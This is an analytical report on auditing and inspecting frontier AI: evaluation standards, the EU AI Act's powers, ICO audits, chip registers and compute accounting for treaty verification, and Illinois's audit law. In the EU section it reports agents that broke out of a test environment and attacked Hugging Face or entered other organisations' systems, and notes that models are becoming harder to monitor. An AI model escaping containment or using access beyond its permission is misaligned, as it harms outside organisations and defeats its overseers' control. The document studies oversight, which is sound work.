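The Code sets out what a company should provide. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio and AVERI, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on what is being evaluated. A test of whether a chatbot gives medical advice may need much less access than a search for hidden abilities.

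SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, describes how it meets the standard's other main conditions. It accepts no payment that depends on its findings and discloses its funding and other possible conflicts of interest. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. In those reports, it states which versions of the model it tested, for how long and with what settings.

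A developer may read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but it has no right to remove a poor result. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 to stop developers from training models on its questions. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the questions others have seen, it may have learned them in training. Developers receive only summary scores, so they can't work on the specific questions a model got wrong.

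AEF-1 leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. SecureBio's rule is to say in the public report if it believes its access was insufficient, which warns readers but does not make up for the missing access. The standard covers evaluations, so an evaluator can meet it without investigating how the company decides to release a model. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed standard for audits that would specify, for example, when a company should let auditors see information about its training process.

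### Rerunning the tests behind the release claim

An auditor with this kind of access could examine the claim "We release no model until it has passed our dangerous-capability tests" much more thoroughly than one who sampled the checklists. Developers accept at least part of the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, says in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that third parties can confirm a developer's evaluations or claims "in appropriate contexts".

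The auditor would first choose several of the year's releases and ask for the stored version of each model that the company tested. Suppose the company recorded that one model gave useful help on 6 of the 200 biology questions, within the company's limit of fewer than ten. The auditor asks the same questions with the same settings and scoring rules. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a result of 8 would be consistent with the record. A result of 40 would suggest that the company had tested a different model, used different settings or scored the answers too generously.

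Rerunning the original test exactly also repeats its weaknesses, so the auditor must question the model as persistently as a determined user would and try a version without refusal training. If these methods get useful help from the model on half of the questions, the auditor can report that the company kept its promise and that its test was too easy to pass.

The auditor must then check that customers are using the model that passed. A company might test one version in March and release a later one in April, perhaps without intending to mislead anyone. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures of models to detect this. An auditor might send thousands of identical prompts to the tested model and the public product, and compare how often each gives particular answers. Filters and hidden instructions can alter the answers even if the model is the same, so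 the auditor also needs to know the product's settings. A match holds only for the day of the comparison, so the auditor would have to repeat the comparison after an update.

If dated logs and approvals also show that the pass came before the release, an AAL-2 auditor could reasonably conclude that the company followed its rule for the sampled releases.

The words "no model" are harder to verify, because the auditor needs a complete list of releases. The auditor could compare the company's list with its public announcements and customer accounts, but a model the company secretly supplied to one customer might appear in neither. AAL-3 auditors, who can examine any system and track the use of computing power, would have a much better chance of finding it.

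### Tests without an agreed pass mark

Nobody can call a test result good or bad without a pass mark, and developers, auditors and governments have not agreed on one for frontier models. An auditor may find that a model gives useful help on 12% of dangerous biology questions without knowing whether 12% is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of audit criteria for frontier AI is universally accepted, and that the existing criteria are not detailed enough. An accountant could fairly object that such testing is research and should not be called an audit until the criteria exist.

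The objection does not affect the part of the audit that verifies claims. There, the auditor uses the company's own statement as the criterion, and does not have to decide how safe a model should be to determine whether the released model is the one that passed.

Test results can also be useful before anyone has agreed on a limit. Many of the problems testers find are clearly faults by the developer's own standards. If a company learns that a simple change of wording gets past its filters, it can repair them. A customer or government can compare the model with its predecessor, or with what a person could find through a web search.

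Where an audit needs a pass mark, the auditor can write it down before seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measurements and conditions for success in advance, as scientists do for some experiments. They would take criteria from laws, published standards and companies' commitments, and ask experts to fill the gaps. Registering the pass mark in advance prevents the company or the auditor from changing it to suit the results, but does not ensure that it was well chosen.

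Someone must still decide how much danger the public should accept, and skill at testing models doesn't give an auditor special authority to make that decision. The objection therefore applies to an auditor who declares a model "safe", but not to one who reports what the model did and names who set the limit it met. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the company to decide how much danger is acceptable.

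## Inspection by a regulator

A developer that invites outside evaluators can decide whom to invite, which models to show them and when their access ends. Supporters of inspection by a regulator argue that such an evaluation is not oversight, however skilled the evaluators are, because the developer can withhold anything that would embarrass it.

The argument for inspection by a regulator is that only a public authority can compel evidence, choose when to inspect and act on what it finds. Voluntary audits tend to reach the companies that least need them, because a company that skipped a test has good reason to decline. A legal duty also protects careful companies from a disadvantage, since their rivals must accept the same cost and risk of embarrassment.

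A regulator can also question a company the day after a rushed launch. If it finds that the company skipped a test, it may be able to fine the company or take the model off the market, while a private auditor can do little more than report the omission. Government institutes that test models under voluntary agreements are similarly limited, because without legal powers they depend on the company's consent as much as a private auditor does.

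### Powers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives such powers to two sets of authorities. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 74* and *Article 101*, and the deeper ones can be used only under certain conditions.

| Power | Who holds it | What must come first |
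|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information about a general-purpose model (Article 91) | Commission | Nothing; a dialogue with the company is optional |
| Evaluate a general-purpose model (Article 92) | Commission | Consultation of the AI Board, which represents member states; if the aim is to check compliance, the Article 91 information must also have proved insufficient |
| See the documents and data sets behind a high-risk system (Article 74) | National authorities | The access must be relevant and necessary to their task |
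| See a high-risk system's source code (Article 74) | National authorities | A reasoned request; the code must be necessary to assess conformity, and other checks must have failed or run out |
| Fine the provider of a general-purpose model (Article 101) | Commission | Preliminary findings and a chance for the company to respond |

The Commission can use an Article 91 request to obtain the documentation the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

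The Commission can open an evaluation for two purposes. The first is to check whether a provider complies with the Act, which the Commission can do only after finding that the documents are not enough to answer the question. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, such as large-scale help with cyberattacks, and Article 92 does not apply that condition here. These investigations typically follow a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, but they can have other triggers.

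The EU AI Act restricts regulators' access to source code more for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. A national authority can see the code of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, only after it has exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or shown that they were insufficient. Notified bodies can likewise get access to trained models only as a last resort. Once the Commission has grounds to evaluate a general-purpose model, Article 92 lets it request source code straight away.

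Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for withholding information or model access as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. The fine makes refusal expensive, though it does not produce the missing evidence. A private auditor's qualified conclusion may not have any comparable financial effect.

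### Access during a model evaluation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission must specify in a decision what access it wants and by when. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and may include the model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". As written, the regulation allows much more access than outside evaluators have had under voluntary arrangements.

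The regulation also covers less obvious ways a provider could obstruct a test. The Commission may set minimum speeds and capacities, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. It may also require the provider to switch off logs of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' questions might work out what the regulator suspected.

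In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and has initial evidence of an infringement.

### Entry to premises

The July 2026 amendment allows AI Office officials to enter a developer's business premises, a power not found in Articles 91 and 92 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). They may also copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. If a company obstructs them, the national authorities must help, with the police if appropriate. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.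 Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft with those in competition law.

The power covers only premises inside the EU, and much of the evidence about an American developer's models is probably in the United States. It also applies only to certain AI systems, not to general-purpose models themselves. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also built the underlying model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would normally qualify. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive role, including systems for law enforcement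 and border management.

### Requests for information since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve for when dialogue is not enough.

It used those powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, which fits the earlier date better. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give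 outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separate requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91 does not treat simple requests separately and requires the provider to reply. In practice, the Commission may give a company that does not reply another chance, since Euractiv describes a second request as the step before a fine.

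The requests followed incidents during tests. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a report by Euronews, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient.

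On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

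Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the reason in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

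Her account supports the case for compulsion, because even a legal duty to report had left gaps. It also shows the limits of asking questions, because a company cannot report what its agents did if it does not know. An investigator would have to search the logs. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called the Commission's action an investigation, but the steps made public by November were requests for information. In October, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

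### Consensual and compulsory audits in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has longer experience of a regulator that can audit with or without consent: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO may audit an organisation that agrees, or serve an assessment notice on one that does not. A notice can require the organisation to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and make staff available for interview. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal. If it fails to comply, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

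The ICO audited developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024 with their consent. Recruiters use these tools to find, screen and select job candidates. The auditors asked whether the tools collected more personal data than they needed, whether the companies had checked them for accuracy and bias, and whether candidates knew how the software used their information. They found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from their name. In its November 2024 report, the ICO said it had made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies had accepted in full or in part.

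The audits can reasonably be called oversight, because they exposed practices that could cost people jobs and the companies agreed to change them. But the companies also knew that the ICO could serve a notice on any that refused, a power no private auditor has. The audits therefore support a more modest version of the argument, that a regulator may be able to work mostly by consent if it can use compulsion when necessary. They do not show how much more the ICO would have found by compulsion, since it did not audit the same companies both ways.

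The ICO can compel evidence only about compliance with data protection law, so an assessment notice would not have widened the subject of the audits. The ICO could use one to check whether a tool treats candidates' data fairly, but not whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

### Compelling evidence for the release claim

Suppose the company behind the release claim sells its models in the EU, and the Commission doubts that every model passed its tests before release.

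The Commission could begin with an Article 91 request for a list of every model the company put on the EU market during the year, with the test report and approval for each. The list would still be the company's statement, but an omission could now lead to a fine, which gives the company a stronger reason to search its records before answering. An employee who knew of an unlisted model could also report it through the whistleblower tool that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched.

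If the documents left doubt about compliance, the Commission could evaluate one of the models. It could demand the weights, the version the company says it tested, and a version without filters. It could then rerun the biology questions and add harder ones, with the company's logging switched off. It could also compare the tested version with the one customers use. If the model powered the company's own chatbot, officials might enter its European offices and copy any release records they found.

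Even so, the Commission would struggle to confirm that the company had tested every model it released. The Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so a version the company supplied to one American customer could fall outside the request.

The Commission would also judge the company against the Act, not against its promise. A launch two days before the final test results would break the promise, but might not break the law if the company had properly assessed the model's risks by other means. Even if the company had kept its promise, the Commission might require it to reduce the model's risks. A regulator can therefore determine whether the company complied with the Act, which is the more important question, without determining whether it kept its promise.

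### Staff and technical skill

Rights of access are of little use to an authority that cannot run demanding tests, and developers can pay specialists far more than a public body can. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. In September, more than a month after its powers took effect, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by Heise, said the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

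Supporters of public inspection can reply that the regulator can use outside experts. Under its rules, the European Commission may appoint them through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or choose members of the scientific panel directly. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security. A company may object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but it does not choose the expert. Article 75a also allows the AI Office to appoint outside auditors for the systems it supervises, and to recover the costs of dealing with non-compliance from the company responsible.

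This reply is persuasive about legal authority, because an expert can use the regulator's powers, but less persuasive about the supply of experts. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know best how to test frontier models learned by testing them for developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission will have few experienced people to choose from if it applies the rule strictly.

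Skilled staff would still lack an agreed standard to inspect against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define what counts as compliance, safety and a frontier model. She notes Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories and accepts that access is necessary. But a team inside a laboratory could watch every test without learning why the company decided to stop testing when it did. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers disclose such decisions without dictating them. This would help an inspector see where a company had set a lenient standard.

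### Litigation over compelled access

A company ordered to give access can contest the order's legal basis, its scope and any fine that follows, while a company that gives access voluntarily has little to sue over. Under the EU rules, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before fining it. The company can answer in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and it can ask to see the Commission's file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

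The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue it therefore does not cover agents that escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The article suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the companies.

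A company would not necessarily escape a penalty by delaying. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and its procedural rules pause that period while a case about its decision is before the Court. Under the EU treaties, a legal challenge does not by itself suspend the decision, although the Court can order a suspension. A company that refused access while it sued would therefore risk a larger penalty if it lost. But a frontier model may be obsolete before a court rules on access to it, so the evidence may come too late to keep a dangerous model off the market, even if it can still be used to punish the company.

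## Verification under a treaty

The European Commission can fine a company that withholds evidence, and the police can help its officials enter a building. Nobody has comparable power over a state that breaks a treaty. A government that wants to hide a large AI project can classify the records, forbid staff to talk, keep foreigners away from the site and order a company to mislead its auditors. Supporters of a treaty to limit AI therefore want inspectors who assume that a state or company may be hiding a model, a training run or an entire data centre.

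Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by comparing the declaration with the things it lists, but to test completeness they have to look for undeclared things in places the state hasn't offered to show them. A state that meant to cheat would probably declare its ordinary data centres accurately and leave out the secret one, so inspectors who could test only correctness would be of little use.

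### The Council of Europe Convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). Legal scholars consider it the first binding international treaty on AI, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

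Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include documentation and monitoring and, where appropriate, tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. Article 26 requires each party to have independent and impartial domestic oversight, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Article 24 requires each party to report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of all the parties.

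The word "audit" does not appear in the Convention. In the accompanying explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) mentions audits only as options, so a party could comply without ordering one. The Council lists audit and certification programmes among many possible forms of oversight, and says that testing "may include providing independent auditors with access to aspects of artificial intelligence systems".

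The Convention gives no party or international body the right to inspect anything in another country. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but, as Portfolio points out, it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. A party's report on itself is much like a management representation, but made by a government.

The Convention also excludes many of the activities that a rival state would worry about. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For most private companies, a party may either apply the Convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through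 the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

The Convention was not in force in late October 2026. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. That ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May, does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state.

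Proposals for AI treaties borrow from arms control so that a state can find out whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model. National oversight gives a state no means of doing this, though it is a reasonable way to make governments protect people's rights at home.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

In nuclear safeguards, an audit is only the first step of an inspection. The operator of a nuclear plant records every batch of nuclear material, and the government sends reports based on those records to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors audit the records by comparing them with the reports. They then check the material themselves by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone moved material between visits.

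Inspectors calculate how much material is missing with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA uses about 8 kg as the amount of plutonium at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

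This method cannot reveal material that never entered the accounts. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued an undeclared weapons programme. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was largely a response to this failure. States that accept it must declare more of their activities, including making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

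The IAEA can also request a special inspection if the information from a state and from routine inspections is not enough. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after its samples conflicted with the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got the evidence they wanted, but the IAEA reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, and other governments had good reason to suspect a serious violation.

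Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party, including a rival government, may request a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, declared or undeclared, and the other party cannot refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, for example if it considers the request frivolous.

The inspected state can protect its secrets through managed access. It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps something from them, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a state that requests one may reveal what its spies know and may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.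 It is therefore unclear how well managed access would work in a real confrontation.

### Inspecting chips and factories

An AI model is much easier to hide than plutonium, because anyone with access to its weights can copy them onto a few storage drives. Most proposals for AI treaties therefore call for tracking the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

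*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a chip register in which states would give an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and details of the machines that make such chips. States could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector who found these chips in an ordinary warehouse could therefore identify a violation without determining what the chips were doing.

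Inspectors would have to start at the factories, since a state could keep a chip off the register from the day it was made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes layered checks in which companies would document each transfer of components through the supply chain and inspectors would visit chip factories. The inspectors would install cameras, interview employees and audit the inventory to establish whether a factory had the capacity it claimed and whether it was making or shipping chips without authorisation. "Audit" here means a count of physical objects. The paper also discusses shared export controls, but calls it doubtful that they would hold if a country later decided to break the agreement.

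Inspectors at data centres could check chip identifiers against the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes periodic visits to declared sites and continuous monitoring of some of them. It draws on existing arms control, in which inspectors count the nuclear weapons on bombers. It also describes inspections in which inspectors first tour the facility, then agree a detailed plan, examine the site and review its records. Such visits need the host state's consent, at least when it joins the treaty.

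### Inspecting how a state uses its chips

A complete register would show where the chips are, but not whether a data centre is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under Article VII, parties would accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. The treaty's technical body would choose and update the methods. Operators would declare the workloads on their chips, and inspectors would check that none was prohibited training.

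The technical body could also slow the connections between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train a large model together, they must constantly exchange results, whereas a much smaller group can usually answer a customer's question on its own. With slow enough connections, a data centre could still serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. The draft compares its monitoring to the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance. Under the draft, a country could keep using its AI chips as long as inspectors could verify that the use was safe, which gives states a reason to accept the intrusion.

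*Keep the Future Human* (2023) relies more on automatic reporting. Custodians of AI hardware would first report their computing totals to a national agency and an international one modelled on the IAEA. Later, the hardware would also send its figures directly to the international agency, so custodians could no longer simply understate them. The agency would agree limits on computation with member states, and could lower them as better algorithms made each chip more productive.

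In the AAL-4 audit of Brundage and colleagues, the examiner also expects cheating, but the audit covers only the developer. A government could train a secret model in a military data centre without involving any private developer, and AAL-4 audits of every developer in the country might miss it. A treaty would also need the chip register and the factory inspections.

### A worked example of compute accounting

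Compute accounting applies the IAEA's sum to chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Suppose the operator of a declared data centre with 20,000 chips accounts for a 30-day month as follows.

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (20,000 chips × 720 hours) | 14.4 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 9.0 million |
| Declared training runs | 3.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.9 million |
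| Unexplained | 1.5 million |

Suppose also that the treaty bans undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. In a large training run, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can achieve. The 1.5 million unexplained chip-hours, or 5.4 billion chip-seconds, would allow about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for two forbidden runs.

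A crashed run or a faulty log might explain the gap, so it doesn't prove cheating. An operator could also hide a gap by exaggerating the time spent on customers' requests. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the entries with the chips' own logs, network traffic and electricity use. They could also repeat a short piece of a declared training run to see whether it took as long as the operator claimed.

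Even if the inspectors could measure chip use to within 5%, the operator could hide 720,000 chip-hours a month, just enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations. With an error of 2%, the operator could not hide that much in one month but could in three. The inspectors would therefore have to keep cumulative accounts and investigate gaps that always fell in the same direction.

A second account covers the chips themselves. Suppose factory records show that a country received 500,000 chips, and inspectors find 480,000 in data centres, 12,000 in storage and proof that another 5,000 were destroyed. The 3,000 unaccounted for are less than 1% of the total, but they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about ten days. A cheat willing to take 180 days would need only about 160 chips.

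Whether inspectors can enforce the treaty therefore depends largely on where it sets the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a secret 180-day run would need about 16,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw more than 20 megawatts, enough to require a large grid connection and cooling equipment that might be visible in satellite images. The 160 chips would draw little more than 200 kilowatts and could run in an ordinary commercial building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* sets a realistic goal for inspectors, which is to verify that there are "not many" advanced chips at undeclared locations. The number of chips that counts as "not many" depends on the limit, and each time the agency lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms, its inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

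### Searching for undeclared models

Suppose a treaty barred developers in every member state from releasing a model before it had passed agreed dangerous-capability tests. A company declares twelve releases for the year and supplies a dated pass for each. A private auditor would probably begin with those twelve, but a treaty inspector would also have to look for any release the company did not declare.

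The inspector could start with the chips' usage and check that each large training run produced either a declared model or a record that the company had abandoned the work. If the company's data centre has 1.5 million unexplained chip-hours, the inspector can request the job logs for that period, interview engineers separately and search the storage systems for weights that match no declared model. The inspector could also compare the data centre's electricity use with its declared work. An engineer might report that the company had trained a special model for the country's security service.

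If the accounts balance, the inspector can be fairly confident that the declared data centres did not train a large secret model. This would not prove that every model in use had passed its tests, because a company can change a declared model's behaviour with a small amount of further training, which could easily fit within the margin of error. It could also acquire stolen weights, which would take almost no computing power for training. Inspectors can check large training runs much more easily, so a treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring states to declare every run above a certain size and leaving smaller changes to national regulators.

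### Feasibility, secrecy and intrusion

Much of this does not yet work. AAL-4 is not yet achievable, and Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to take part in early trials of its methods. A chip register would also be hard to start, because companies have already sold large numbers of advanced chips without one. Inspectors would have to reconstruct those sales from factory, customs and company records, which might all omit smuggled chips.

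Supporters can reply that inspectors do not need to find every chip. A cheat would have to obtain chips, power, a building and skilled staff without leaving a trace in any of the records, and keep everyone involved silent. Older chips also wear out or become uncompetitive, so the unregistered stock should matter less each year if inspectors control new production. This reply is convincing for a treaty that limits very large training runs, but much weaker if the limit is as low as 10²⁴ operations, which a cheat could exceed with a few racks of chips and a small team.

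Governments will also worry that a foreign inspector in a data centre could learn about military projects or help to steal a model's weights. Exempting military sites, as the Council of Europe's Convention exempts national defence, would avoid this but would let a government hide a secret data centre at one. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead allows challenge inspections of military sites and protects secrets through managed access. Inspectors could similarly count covered racks and check serial numbers without seeing a screen. Checking what the chips are computing is more sensitive, and would depend on technical methods that reveal only whether the use is permitted.

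The intrusion would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. Continuous monitoring at commercial data centres could expose customers' private data, and an employee who spoke honestly to an inspector might face prison for revealing state secrets. MIRI in effect answers that anyone who wants to keep using the chips must accept supervision. Countries might agree to this if they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, as they accept nuclear inspectors, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to.

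Chip counts and site visits could probably begin first, because they rely on methods arms inspectors already use and because they reveal relatively little about what a data centre does. States could use them to verify a cap on the number of chips at each site well before anyone could verify a rule about what those chips may be used to train.

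## Laws that require a private audit

Several legislatures have ordered companies to hire private auditors, though no government has yet accepted treaty inspectors for AI. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Illinois passed an audit law for frontier developers in July 2026, and two members of the US Congress have drafted a federal one. The table lists, for each text, the answers to the five questions for an audit clause.

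| Question | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft | New York City Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against what criteria? | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | The law, and whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | A formula for comparing groups of candidates, with no pass mark | The Act's duties and any voluntary codes the platform has joined |
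| On what evidence? | "Materials" reasonably necessary for the audit | Records, staff and systems | Data on past candidates, or test data | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions |
| By whom? | A third party the developer hires | A federally licensed body the developer hires | An independent auditor, hired by the employer or the software's vendor | An independent organisation the platform hires |
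| Reported to whom? | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | A federal agency | The employer, which publishes a summary | Regulators in full; the public with redactions |
| With what right to insist? | A right to the materials, enforceable only by the state | Full access, with fines of up to $1 million a day | None for the auditor | A right of access, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

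### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than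 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes control.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is safe.

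Suppose a company writes into its framework that every model must pass its dangerous-capability tests before release. Releasing a model before it passes would then violate the Act, which requires a developer to comply with its own framework. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so a preview for selected customers counts as a release, while use by the company's own staff does not. But the company still sets the tests and the pass mark, and it can weaken them during the year if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

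The audit does not cover some of the Act's duties. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state within 72 hours. That duty is in a different section from the one the auditor examines, so an auditor could approve the developer's plan for responding to incidents without checking whether the developer reported last year's incidents.

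The Act requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing company accounts, and they provide no criteria for testing a frontier model. The Act also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could both report substantial compliance after very different amounts of work, and a reader would notice only by comparing their descriptions of method.

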